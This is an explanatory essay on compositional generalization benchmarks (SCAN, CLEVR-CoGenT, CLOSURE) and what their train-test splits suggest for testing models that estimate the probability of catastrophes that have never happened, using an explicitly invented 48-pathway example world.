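# What systematic generalization benchmarks teach about holding out catastrophe mechanisms

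## What it means to hold out a mechanism

Systematic generalization is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts and rules. Between 2017 and 2020, machine-learning researchers built several benchmarks (standard datasets with a fixed way of scoring) to test whether neural networks have this ability. They trained a network on some combinations of words, colours or shapes and tested it on other combinations of the same ones. The scenes and sentences in these benchmarks are simple and artificial, but their design is relevant to how we test a system that estimates the probability of an unprecedented disaster.

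We can check a weather forecaster who often gives a 30 per cent chance of rain by counting how often it rained on those days, but we have no such record for a catastrophe that has never happened. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews 67 published estimates across 13 kinds of hazard, and quotes Carl Sagan's remark that apocalyptic predictions "are not amenable to experimental verification — at least not more than once". One method in the review breaks the unprecedented event into a chain of events that do have precedents, estimates the probability of each given the one before, and multiplies them. For a pandemic that starts from influenza research, the chain is a laboratory infection followed by a failure of biosecurity. Two published estimates of this risk, from the same simple model, differ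 by more than seven orders of magnitude, and no record exists that could show which is closer to the truth.

Careful calculation does not close the gap either. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out, an expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe really gives the probability on condition that the argument behind the calculation is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument. Then

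P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A),

and the calculation supplies only P(X | A). Suppose, with invented numbers, that it comes to one in a billion, that one such argument in a thousand has a serious flaw, and that the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance where the argument fails. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times the figure the expert announced. Human judgement meets the same obstacle: *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that nobody can evaluate forecasters' track records on an event that has yet to occur.

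The designer of a synthetic world, such as a simulation of droughts, suppliers and water systems, sets the probability of every step. The designer can therefore calculate the true probability of each disaster, or measure it by running the simulation many times. To test a model, the designer can keep one route to disaster out of its training data, leave that route active in the test world, and compare the model's estimate with the true probability.

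A *mechanism* is a rule in the simulated world by which one state causes another. A *catastrophe pathway* is a chain of mechanisms from a trigger to a catastrophic end state. A *mechanism holdout* is a test that keeps a mechanism or a whole pathway out of the training data but leaves it active in the test world.

Some AI safety researchers want estimators that would pass such a test. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "Scientist AI", a system that explains events and estimates their probability without pursuing goals of its own. It could serve as a guardrail by estimating the probability that another AI's proposed action leads to harm, and blocking the action if that probability passed a threshold. A later technical paper on the design, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026),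 argues that training is unlikely to produce a predictor with hidden harmful aims. It leaves open whether a finite dataset holds enough information to recognize the relevant hazards, and it sets aside honest mistakes that come from lack of data, the kind of mistake a mechanism holdout is meant to detect.

### The argument from systematicity

The idea that understanding one combination should bring an understanding of others has a history in the philosophy of mind. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* argued against the view that the mind is, at the level psychology describes, a neural network, meaning a large number of simple units whose connections strengthen or weaken with experience. Their argument starts from the fact that anyone who knows English and can say that John loves the girl also knows how to say that the girl loves John.

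A person who had learned English by memorizing an enormous phrase book could understand a sentence about Granny's cat on Uncle Arthur's mat without understanding one about Uncle Arthur's cat on Granny's mat, because each entry can be learned without the others. Vocabulary works this way, and a speaker may know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer". Grammar works differently, because the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property *systematicity*.

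Their explanation is that sentences have parts. Suppose "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases, "loves" is a transitive verb, and a sentence can consist of a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase. Anyone who knows this pattern can form four sentences, including "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl". The meanings of these sentences follow only with a further premise, which they call the principle of compositionality: a word makes approximately the same contribution to the meaning of every expression in which it occurs. Idioms are an exception, since knowing the meanings of "kicked" and "bucket" doesn't help someone understand that a man who kicked the bucket has died.

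They then extended the argument to thought: people who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They expected much the same of animals, and thought it unlikely that an animal could learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle but never learn to choose the one with the triangle larger than the square. They concluded that mental representations have parts too. A network might still implement such a system, much as a circuit runs a program, but they denied that the network alone could explain why minds are systematic.

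This claim is about explanation, so it is stronger than any claim about test scores. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate the difference with a language of four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A list of the four would handle this language perfectly but would not explain why every speaker has all four sentences and never only three. The survey *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) likewise interprets the original argument as being about the structure of representations.

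The dispute continues. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, said they had met the challenge by training a network on a changing stream of small compositional tasks. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that the same network struggles with rules only slightly outside its training range and behaves unsystematically on many problems within it. They add that even if the network had behaved well throughout, the explanation would still have been missing.

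A disaster estimator's behaviour matters more than its internal representations, because a guardrail that puts the right probability on a new danger has done its job. But nobody can test it on every danger, and an explanation of why it handles new combinations would be a reason to trust it on untested ones.

### From an argument to a test

A behavioural test needs some measure of how new its test items are. Hadley (1992), in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, graded systematicity by the distance between training and test sentences. A network is weakly systematic if it handles new sentences after training in which every word appeared in every position it can take. It is quasi-systematic if it can also handle a sentence embedded in another, such as "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom", but only after seeing "Tom" as the object of a simple sentence. Strong systematicity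 requires handling words correctly in positions where they never appeared in training. Hadley's example is a child at the zoo who asks what an otter is, is told and shown one, and soon says that this otter is chasing the other one, though she has never heard the word as the subject of a sentence.

The grading exposed a weakness in the experiments of the time. St. John and McClelland generated all 2,000 sentences of a small language with ten nouns and ten verbs, trained a network on 1,750 of them and tested it on the other 250, apparently picked at random. The network assigned the correct meaning to 97 per cent of the test sentences. But each noun fills a given position in a tenth of the language, or 200 sentences. Training would have missed a noun in that position only if all 200 had landed among the 250 test sentences, and random selection would almost never do this. So the network had almost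 certainly been trained on every word in every position, and its 97 per cent score was evidence only of weak systematicity.

The choice that Hadley was criticizing, how to divide a dataset into training and test examples, is now called a *split*. A *random split* assigns examples by chance, so the training and test sets do not differ systematically. Benchmark designers use it as a control. A model that fails on a random split has not learned the task, so its failure on a harder split would mean little. In a *systematic split*, the designer puts certain combinations only in the test set.

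These benchmarks combine *primitives*, the smallest meaningful parts, such as a verb, a colour or a single cause in a simulated world. A *composition rule* determines the meaning or effect of a combination from the meanings or effects of its parts. In the command language of *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2018), "jump" is a primitive, and the rule for "twice" doubles any action, so "jump twice" means two jumps. Most of the benchmarks that ask for a sequence score it by *exact match*, which counts an output as right only if every symbol is right. A model that answers "jump twice" with three jumps therefore gets no credit, even though the first two are right.

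A systematic split requires a model to handle new combinations, which the principle of compositionality alone does not. In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) start from the linguist Barbara Partee's version of the principle, which says that the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and on how the syntax combines them. They observe that this excludes nothing by itself. Even a phrase book satisfies it, by treating each sentence as a single part with its own meaning. Only a demand for new combinations can distinguish the phrase book from a grammar, and the first of their five tests makes that demand by checking whether a model recombines known parts and rules.

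The experiments often use two kinds of network, recurrent networks and Transformers. A recurrent network processes its input one word at a time, updating a numerical summary after each word. In a translation task, a second recurrent network then produces the output step by step from that summary. A Transformer, the design behind today's large language models, processes all the words of an input in parallel and uses a mechanism called attention to calculate how much each word should draw on every other. Early experiments usually trained these networks from scratch on the benchmark alone. Later ones often began with *pretraining*, which means training on a large body of general data before any training or prompting on the benchmark. Pretraining complicates a holdout because the general data may contain combinations that are missing from the benchmark's training examples.

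### A world with 48 pathways

In a small world invented for illustration, each disaster starts with one of four triggers, spreads in one of four ways and ends in one of three states. Nobody has built this world as a dataset, and its numbers are made up.

| Trigger | How the harm spreads | End state |
|---|---|---|
| Storm | Overload | Blackout |
| Drought | Failure of a shared supplier | Water failure |
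| Software fault | Hoarding | Hospital closure |
| Strike by workers | Lost communications | |

Any of the four triggers can set off any of the four ways of spreading, and any way of spreading can lead to any of the three end states, which gives 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 pathways. Sixteen mechanisms link a trigger to a way of spreading and twelve link a way of spreading to an end state, so 28 mechanisms make up all 48 pathways.

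The held-out pathway runs from drought to the failure of a shared supplier to water failure. For example, a drought could halt a chemical plant that several towns depend on to treat their water. If drought strikes in one simulated year in ten, a drought brings down the shared supplier one time in twenty, and that failure cuts off the water one time in twenty-five, the pathway has a probability of 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.0002 a year, or once in 5,000 simulated years. The total probability of water failure is higher because fifteen other pathways also lead to it.

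The training data contain the other 47 pathways but not this one, and all 28 mechanisms still appear in them. In two pathways, drought causes the shared supplier to fail, which leads to a blackout or a hospital closure. In three others, a storm, a software fault or a strike causes the supplier to fail, which cuts off the water. A designer could instead remove the link between drought and supplier failure altogether, a harsher holdout that would eliminate all three pathways containing that link. How the designer removes a pathway affects what a model could still infer about it.

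A model that had memorized 47 disasters separately would have no basis for estimating the probability of the forty-eighth. If it had learned the mechanisms instead, it could multiply the probabilities along the held-out chain of events and get an estimate near 0.0002.

### The analogy

The benchmarks can test a comparison in which primitives correspond to mechanisms, sentences to pathways, and held-out combinations to disasters without precedent. Words that a model has trained on only in other sentences are like causes that people have seen only in other accidents.

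Existing work on causation already connects causal mechanisms with recombination. The world model that Bengio and colleagues want for their Scientist AI would consist of many simple causal mechanisms, each involving as few variables as possible, which a model could recombine. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) connects the recombination of components with the principle that causal mechanisms are independent of one another, and describes new combinations as ones that had zero probability in training. *Test Time Training for Supervised Causal Learning* (2026) comes closer to holding out a mechanism, with a setting in which the training data include every type of causal mechanism, causal graph and random noise, but not the particular combinations in the test. However, the task is to recover which variables influence which, and a model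 can do that well without estimating the probability of a rare event.

The analogy could fail in more than one way. A benchmark sentence has a single right answer, but a pathway has a probability, and an estimate of it can be wrong by a little or by a factor of a million. A benchmark's grammar also determines which combinations make sense, while some real-world chains of causes cannot occur and deserve a probability near zero. The most important premise is that a part contributes the same thing in every combination, which is not true of words in idioms. Multiplying probabilities along the chain gives the right figure only if a supplier failure threatens the water supply to the same degree whatever caused it. If a drought has already emptied the reservoirs, the same failure may be far more dangerous than after a storm, and a model that had learned every mechanism correctly from the other 47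 pathways would still underestimate the probability.

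## CLEVR-CoGenT: new pairings of colour and shape

Colour and shape suit a systematic split because any shape can have any colour. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) is a dataset of questions about computer-drawn scenes. In a version now known as CoGenT (Compositional Generalization Test), some pairings of colour and shape appear only at test time.

The dataset's name alludes to Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching. Similarly, if most questions about what covers the ground come with snowy photographs, a network can learn to answer "snow" without using the image. A *shortcut* is a way to get test items right without the ability the test should measure, and much of CLEVR's design is meant to remove shortcuts or at least count them.

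### Scenes and questions with known answers

To make each CLEVR image, a program picks three to ten objects at random and gives each one a shape (cube, sphere or cylinder), one of two sizes, one of two materials (shiny metal or matte rubber), one of eight colours and a position. The objects and the spatial relations between them form a *scene graph*. Graphics software draws the image from this graph, so the designers know everything the image contains.

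The questions are also generated from programs. "How many red things are there?" comes from a program that takes all the objects in the scene, keeps the red ones and counts them. A template turns the program into English, and running the program on the scene graph gives the right answer. The generator rejects questions with no unique answer and questions with unnecessary detail, such as a request for the colour of the cube to the right of the sphere when the scene has only one cube. It also balances the answers to similar questions, so that the wording alone is little help in guessing the answer. Johnson and colleagues checked this with a network that never saw the images. On colour questions it scored about 12.5 per cent, which is what random guessing among eight colours would give.

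### Swapping the palettes

CoGenT has two versions of this world. Models train on condition A and take the test in both.

| | Cubes | Cylinders | Spheres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition A | grey, blue, brown, yellow | red, green, purple, cyan | all eight colours |
| Condition B | red, green, purple, cyan | grey, blue, brown, yellow | all eight colours |

Three shapes and eight colours make 24 pairings. Condition A contains 16 of them, and the other eight appear only in condition B. A model trained on A has seen many cubes in other colours, as well as red cylinders and red spheres, but never a red cube. *On transfer learning using a MAC model variant* (2018) reports a training set of 70,000 images and 699,960 questions, so the model has plenty of data.

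The best network in the original experiments used attention to pick out the relevant part of the image. After training on A, it named the colour of cubes and cylinders correctly 85 per cent of the time in A and 51 per cent in B. The score in B is far above guessing. A network that had learned A's palettes as strict rules would have scored zero there, because no cube in B has a colour that cubes had in A.

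A fall from 85 to 51 could have several causes, but the results on other questions rule some out. All the networks did about as well on the colour of spheres in B as in A, so B's images were not harder in general and the networks had not lost the ability to name colours. On the material of cubes and cylinders, the attention network fell only from 90 to 81 per cent, and the other networks did not fall at all. The training scenes had no red metal cubes, but they did have metal cubes and red metal objects, and they did not tie material to shape. The fall was mostly confined to the colour of cubes and cylinders, which the split had tied to shape in A and changed in B.

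The material control is weaker than it looks, because random guessing gets half of those questions right. If the network guessed at random whenever it failed on a new pairing, the fall in accuracy from 90 to 81 per cent would mean it guessed on about 22 per cent of the material questions, and the fall from 85 to 51 per cent would mean it guessed on about 47 per cent of the colour questions. The colour effect would then be roughly twice the material effect, rather than nearly four times.

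A mechanism holdout needs a control like the spheres in CLEVR-CoGenT, which can be any colour in both training and test. In the invented world with 48 pathways, the route from storm to overload to blackout is familiar from training, so a model should still estimate it correctly in the test world.

### Right answers without all the steps

Every question is a program, so Johnson and colleagues could measure how much of it a model needed. For example, a scene might have two brown cubes and a cylinder of another colour, with the question "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" The program has seven functions, which together start from the whole scene, find the cylinder, look behind it, find the cube there and read its colour. Because both cubes are brown, a model that ignores the cylinder also answers "brown". Johnson and colleagues removed functions from the program as long as the answer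 stayed the same, and called what was left the *effective question*. In this example it is "What color is the cube?", which has four functions.

On questions about an object's properties, accuracy had no clear relation to the length of the full program, but it fell as the effective question got longer. Many long questions could be answered in fewer steps than their full programs used, so measuring length by the full program had hidden the networks' difficulty with long chains of reasoning.

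Models could also use position as a shortcut. If only one purple cube is in the front half of the image, a model can find "the purple cube in front of the yellow sphere" without locating the sphere. To identify such questions, Johnson and colleagues changed the meaning of "in front of" to "in the front half of the image", did the same for the other directions, and ran each question's program again. If the answer stayed the same, absolute position was enough to answer the question. After they excluded these questions, the attention network did significantly worse on questions about objects' properties. On counting questions, no network did better than the one that never saw the images. On questions about whether an object existed, none did better than a rule that always gave the most common answer for the type of question.

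The same analysis applies to a chain of causes. A model could ignore the held-out pathway and still estimate the total probability of water failure almost correctly, because other pathways also lead to water failure. The held-out pathway would then not be part of the effective question.

### Later models and the cost of retraining

CoGenT remained hard after models began to do well on CLEVR. *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (2017) describes a system designed around composition. One network translates the question into a program, and small trained modules, one for each function, carry it out. A module for "red" and a module for "cube" should work together on a red cube, but the system scored 96.6 per cent in A and 73.7 per cent in B. According to the paper, nothing in training pushes a model that never sees a red cube to learn that "red" refers to colour and not to shape.

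*FiLM* (Perez, Strub and colleagues, 2017) instead used a general-purpose network in which the question rescales and shifts the signals in the image-processing layers. Its accuracy was 98.3 per cent in condition A and 75.6 per cent in condition B. Among other things, the network had learned that cubes are not cyan. This was true in every training scene, and relying on it reduced the training error.

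A forecaster faces the same ambiguity. Training data without red cubes are consistent both with a world where red cubes are impossible and with one where they haven't appeared yet. In the invented world, a model that gives the held-out pathway a probability of zero fits the training data slightly better than one that gives the correct probability of 0.0002. CoGenT is easier in one respect, because the model is shown the red cube, while a forecaster has to assign a probability before anything has shown that the event can happen.

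Perez and colleagues also found that the network had learned some of what it needed for the new pairings but did not use it. To count cyan cubes, for example, they took the internal settings that the network computes for a question about cyan spheres, added those for brown cubes and subtracted those for brown spheres. This calculation was possible because spheres appear in every colour. It could be applied to a third of the questions in B, and raised accuracy on them from 71.5 to 80.7 per cent.

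*TbD-net*, the system in *Transparency by Design* (2018), produces a map of the parts of the image it attends to at each step, which helps to locate the failure. After training on A, it identified an object's shape with a probability of 0.90 for A's pairings and 0.22 for B's. For colour, the figures were 0.91 and 0.84. It found a brown cylinder when asked to look for brown things, although it had never seen one in training, but missed a cyan cube when asked to look for cubes. It had learned to use colour to identify shape but not shape to identify colour, perhaps because colour is easier to read from an image.

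This finding also makes the original result harder to interpret. To answer a question about the cube's colour, a network must first find the cube, so one that doesn't recognize red cubes will get the answer wrong even if it can identify red. The fall from 85 to 51 per cent shows which questions the network gets wrong but doesn't identify the step that causes the errors.

Researchers then tested whether a little training on B would restore the lost accuracy. They *fine-tuned* the models (trained them further) on about 30,000 questions from B. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a slightly modified version of the attention network from the CLEVR experiments as a baseline.

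| Model | A, before | B, before | A, after | B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention baseline | 80.3 | 68.7 | 75.7 | 75.8 |
| Program-based system | 96.6 | 73.7 | 76.1 | 92.7 |
| FiLM | 98.3 | 75.6 | 80.8 | 96.9 |
| TbD-net | 98.8 | 75.4 | 96.9 | 96.3 |

The program-based system and FiLM learned B's pairings of colour and shape but lost much of their accuracy on A's. A test on B alone would have shown only the improvement. TbD-net kept nearly all its accuracy on A, although its probability of identifying a shape correctly there fell from 0.90 to 0.77. *Inferring and Executing Programs* suggests that fine-tuning on both conditions together would reduce the loss of accuracy on A.

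*The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey, reports that many models with nearly perfect CLEVR scores did substantially worse on B than on A. One example is MAC, a network that works through a question step by step and stores intermediate results in a memory. According to the survey, later remedies reduced the failure but did not eliminate it.

### Scores up to 2026

Scores in B have risen slowly. *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Reasoning on Dependency Trees* (2018), whose model follows the grammatical structure of the question, reports 83.5 per cent. The highest score in a recent comparison is 88.2 per cent, achieved by DEAL, the system in *Disentanglement-Based Equivariant Learning for Compositional VQA* (Du, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). DEAL scored 99.2 per cent in A, so its error rate was still about fifteen times higher in B. The comparison leaves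 out *NeSyCoCo* (Kamali, Barezi and Kordjamshidi, 2025), which uses a language model to write the programs and also reports a state-of-the-art result on CoGenT.

DEAL trains on combinations missing from the training images by altering the internal features that represent single concepts and requiring its answers to change accordingly. The same network already scored 84.3 per cent in B without this step or a companion step that keeps the concepts separate. Du and colleagues list DEAL as having no extra help from pretraining, but it uses a pretrained object detector and pretrained word representations, which may account for part of its lead over the models of 2017.

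Neither symbolic programs nor pretraining guarantees a good score. In the same comparison, NS-VQA, which turns the image into a list of objects and executes the program exactly, scored 99.8 per cent in A and 63.9 in B. A program executed exactly can still give the wrong answer if the list of objects is wrong. MDETR, pretrained on 1.3 million pairs of images and text, fell from 99.8 to 76.7. These totals include questions that the new pairings don't affect, such as those about spheres, so they understate the failure on the new pairings.

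Some systems now answer ordinary CLEVR questions without CLEVR training. *NePTune* (2025) reports 90.25 per cent for a general vision-language model and 92.65 for its own system, which adds programs. Neither score is evidence about held-out pairings, because the models' general training data may well include red cubes.

Better vision may not be enough either. Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, built several similar worlds, one of which has 192 kinds of object that differ in shape, size and material. They reserved a fifth of the kinds for testing and trained on 80, 40 or 20 per cent of all kinds. With a strong pretrained vision network, accuracy on the reserved kinds was 85.4, 70.3 and 55.4 per cent respectively. They then gave the answering network the true properties of every object instead of the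 image. It scored almost 100 per cent after the most varied training, but only about 80 per cent after the least varied. The lack of variety in the training data is therefore a likely cause of the lower scores. A 2025 study tested the effect of variety by changing the number of colours in CLEVR.

### CLOSURE: familiar images, new questions

CoGenT changes the images but not the forms of the questions, and *CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) does the opposite. CLEVR's questions can identify an object by its position ("left of the red cube") or by a match with another object ("the same size as the red cube"). The original templates never use a match in certain places, for example after "or". CLOSURE's seven tests put matches in such places, as in a request to count "cubes or cylinders that are the same size as the red object". Each test has a control that uses the most similar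 questions in ordinary CLEVR, such as the same kind of question with "behind" in place of "the same shape as".

Most models did much worse on the tests than on the controls. MAC lost between 15 and 35 per cent of its control accuracy on six of the seven tests. NS-VQA scored above 95 per cent on the four tests without "and" or "or", but averaged only 33 per cent on the test with "and". This failure came from the network that translates questions into programs, since that was the only part of NS-VQA that learned from the questions.

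Bahdanau and colleagues then supplied the correct programs to systems made of trained modules. Accuracy on one of the "or" tests was still only 45 per cent with the modules from *Inferring and Executing Programs*, but 91.5 per cent with redesigned modules that pass one another a short list of numbers instead of a large image-like array. The parts of a modular system can therefore fail in new arrangements even when the arrangement is correct.

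After the researchers added only 36 questions from each test to the training data, the program-based systems matched their control accuracy on six of the seven tests, while MAC remained 5 to 20 percentage points short on most of them. On the seventh test, the one with "and", the program-based systems did well if the researchers supplied the programs for the new examples. They mostly failed when the systems had to find the programs by trial and error, because they gave the right program such a low probability that they never tried it.

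## SCAN: a known verb in new commands

SCAN, a dataset that Lake and Baroni introduced in 2018, has no images, so a network's errors can't come from vision. By contrast, a network that gives the wrong answer about a red cube in an image may have failed at seeing, at reading or at combining the two. In SCAN, a network receives a command such as "jump twice" and must produce the sequence of actions that carries it out. In the best-known split, the training data include "jump" only as a command by itself, and the network is then tested on thousands of longer commands that contain it.

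### Thirteen words and six actions

SCAN's commands use thirteen words. Four are verbs ("walk", "look", "run" and "jump"), and the others are "turn", "left", "right", "opposite", "around", "twice", "thrice", "and" and "after". The six possible actions are WALK, LOOK, RUN, JUMP, a left turn (LTURN) and a right turn (RTURN).

| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| jump opposite left | LTURN LTURN JUMP |
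| jump around left | LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP |
| turn around left | LTURN LTURN LTURN LTURN |
| jump twice | JUMP JUMP |
| walk and jump | WALK JUMP |
| walk after jump | JUMP WALK |

The command "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice" has two halves, joined by "and" and carried out in order. "Jump around left" means a left turn and a jump, done four times, which makes eight actions, and "twice" doubles them to sixteen. "Walk opposite right" means two right turns and a walk, and "thrice" turns these three actions into nine. Lake and Baroni counted an answer as correct only if it matched the full sequence of 25 actions exactly.

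The grammar has 34 basic phrases, such as "jump around left". Each can stand alone or with "twice" or "thrice", which gives 102 simple commands. Joining any two of these with "and" or "after" gives another 2 × 102² = 20,808, so SCAN has 20,910 commands, each with exactly one right answer.

### One set of networks, four splits

Lake and Baroni tested 180 recurrent networks of three kinds, with and without attention. The networks varied in the number and size of their layers and in the amount of dropout (switching off units at random during training to discourage memorization). They trained each network five times on every split, from different random starting points, and averaged the results.

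For each split, the table gives the percentage accuracy of the network that did best on that split and of the network that did best overall. The best overall was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network with learned gates that control what it keeps from earlier words.

| Split | Training commands | Test commands | Best on this split | Best overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80 per cent of all commands | The other 20 per cent | 99.8 | 99.7 |
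| Length | Up to 22 actions | 24 to 48 actions | 20.8 | 13.8 |
| "Turn left" | "Turn left" alone, and all commands without it | Longer commands with "turn left" | 90.3 | 90.0 |
| "Jump" | "Jump" alone, and all commands without it | Longer commands with "jump" | 1.2 | 0.08 |

On the random split, the overall-best network needed little training data. It scored about 93 per cent after training on 4 per cent of the commands, 54 per cent after training on 2 per cent, and 5 per cent after training on 1 per cent. But even the 2 per cent sample contained every simple command that appeared in its test set, on average eight times each. The test therefore mostly required the network to join two simple commands from its training data, a weakness Hadley had also found in the tests used in much earlier experiments.

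On the length split, the training set has 16,990 commands and the test set 3,920. The test commands use familiar words and rules, and only the number of actions is new. Nearly all the right answers came from the shortest test sequences, and accuracy dropped sharply between 25 and 26 actions. The overall-best network answered correctly only on commands of eight or nine words. In training, the longest action sequences always came with commands of that length, so the network succeeded where the test looked most like the training data and failed on shorter commands with long answers, such as "jump around left thrice", which takes 24 actions.

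One possible explanation is that the networks could produce the right actions but stopped too early. Lake and Baroni tested this by making the networks continue until they had produced the correct number of actions. Accuracy rose from 20.8 to 60.2 per cent for the best network and from 13.8 to 23.6 per cent for the overall-best network. Stopping too early was therefore part of the problem, but even with this help, the best network's accuracy fell from about 96 per cent on sequences of 24 actions to 23 per cent on sequences of 48.

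### Why "turn left" was easy and "jump" was not

The last two splits look the same if you consider only their commands. In each, the network trains on one command by itself and on every command that doesn't contain it. Lake and Baroni repeated the isolated command until it made up about a tenth of all training presentations, so that the network would learn it well. Yet the same network scored 90 per cent on one split and almost zero on the other.

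Their explanation is that training shows the network how LTURN, the action for "turn left", fits into longer sequences. The network has to produce LTURN for many other commands, such as "walk left", which becomes LTURN WALK. JUMP appears in training only as the complete answer to a one-word command.

The splits differ in two other ways that make "turn left" easier. The words "turn" and "left" both occur separately in training, in commands such as "turn right twice" and "walk left", while "jump" occurs only on its own. "Turn left" also occurs in only three of the 102 simple commands, while "jump" occurs in 21. The "turn left" test has 1,208 commands and the "jump" test has 7,706. The contrast between the splits supports the explanation about outputs, but these other differences may also contribute to it.

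Networks that failed on "jump" had learned from the training data, but the data fit more than one rule. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2019) point out in *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions* that the training set fits perfectly with the rule that no command of more than one word involves the action JUMP. It also fits the rule of answering JUMP to any command containing "jump", which *What they do when in doubt* (2020) contrasts with the intended grammar. The same ambiguity arose in CLEVR-CoGenT, where every training scene fit the rule that cubes are never cyan.

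The networks' internal summaries of commands point to the same problem. In the overall-best network, the summary of "run" had a similarity of 0.73 to that of "look" and 0.65 to that of "walk", where 1 is the maximum. The summary of "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15 to its nearest neighbour, "run". The network had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs, so what it had learned about "run twice" did not carry over to "jump twice".

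Although the networks succeeded on "turn left", their remaining errors were strange. In a typical run, the overall-best network made 45 errors, all on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. It carried out "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left", which a person who could do the first would be unlikely to get wrong.

Mechanism holdouts can differ in the same way. In the invented world with 48 pathways, holding out the route from drought to supplier failure to water failure is closer to the "turn left" test, because the training data still contain water failures with other causes. If droughts appeared in training only as dry years with no consequences, the data would fit the rule that droughts are harmless, and the test would be closer to "jump". A designer who reports only that the pathway was missing from training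 doesn't tell readers which kind of test it was, and in SCAN the scores on the two kinds were 90 per cent for "turn left" and 1 per cent for "jump".

### A few more examples of "jump"

The isolated command "jump" is an *exposure example*, a training example that shows the held-out item in a limited context. Lake and Baroni thought it might be too little evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, so they added longer "jump" commands to the training data. With 8 of them, the network that had done best on "jump" scored 38.3 per cent on the remaining commands. It scored 77.8 per cent with 16 and 88.4 per cent with 32.

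A learner that knew the rule for "twice" and knew that "jump" was a verb would need no such examples. The gradual rise suggests that the network was accumulating evidence about particular patterns. Even a small leak could therefore inflate scores on a test of unprecedented events, since 16 stray examples among thousands of commands raised the score here from about 1 to 78 per cent.

The height of the curve depends heavily on the network and its training. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) set aside a tenth of the training examples to decide when to stop training, and used a GRU (gated recurrent unit), a simpler relative of the LSTM, with attention. The table compares its accuracy in per cent with that of Lake and Baroni's network. The last row is for a GRU that did not receive the actions it had already produced as input.

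| Longer "jump" commands in training | 0 | 1 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake and Baroni | 1.2 | – | 38.3 | 77.8 | 88.4 |
| GRU with attention | 12.5 | 58.2 | 88.0 | 98.3 | 99.6 |
| The same, without its own previous outputs | 0.7 | 70.9 | 99.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 |

Bastings and colleagues list lower figures for Lake and Baroni's network, 15.3 per cent with 8 examples and 70.2 per cent with 16, which would widen the gap further. In their own experiment, a single longer command raised accuracy from under 1 per cent to about 71 per cent.

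Better training also improved a result from outside SCAN. Lake and Baroni had taught an English–French translation network the invented adjective "daxy" with the single sentence "I am daxy", and it translated only one of eight new sentences correctly. With the revised training, a GRU translated 71 per cent of them correctly. Part of what had looked like a general limit of recurrent networks came from one training procedure, though no version came close to solving "jump" from the isolated command alone.

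### What a high score can hide

The last row of the table comes from a criticism of SCAN itself. A recurrent network normally receives each output as an input to the next step. This helps in translation because the next word of a French sentence depends on the words before it. SCAN's outputs have hardly any such dependencies. To carry out "walk and jump thrice", a network can move a pointer along the command, translate each verb and count the repetitions.

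Bastings and colleagues tested this by cutting the connection from the previous output. The weakened GRU still scored 100 per cent on the random split, and it scored 90.8 per cent on "turn left", compared with 59.1 per cent for the intact network. Without the connection, the network was less able to model the output, so it had fewer chances to pick up accidental regularities in it.

They then reversed the task, called NACS, and asked the network for a command that would produce a given sequence of actions. This requires the network to keep track of what it has already written. The sequence WALK JUMP, for example, could come from "walk and jump" or "jump after walk", so the choice between "and" and "after" depends on which verb the network wrote first. An answer is correct if carrying it out produces the original actions.

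| Accuracy in per cent | SCAN, random | NACS, random | SCAN, "turn left" | NACS, "turn left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU with attention | 100.0 | 99.8 | 59.1 | 55.9 |
| Without its own previous outputs | 100.0 | 51.2 | 90.8 | 16.9 |

On SCAN alone, the weakened network would have seemed the better generalizer, but every network scored below 1 per cent on the reversed "jump" split. The criticism therefore applies only to high scores on SCAN, which a network may reach through a shortcut. A low score still counts as a failure, because the test has such a simple solution.

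### Familiar words in a new arrangement

The "jump" split requires the network both to learn a word from a single context and to use it in new ones. In *Rearranging the Familiar*, Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018) argued that the original failure might have more to do with learning the new word than with combining words. They designed splits in which every word is thoroughly familiar and only the arrangement is new, and trained the LSTM that had performed best overall in the earlier study on each split.

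| Phrase held out of training | Accuracy on commands with it |
|---|---|
| "Jump around right" | 98.4 per cent |
| Any verb with "opposite right" | 47.6 per cent |
| Any verb with "right" | 23.5 per cent |
| Any verb with "around right" | 2.5 per cent |

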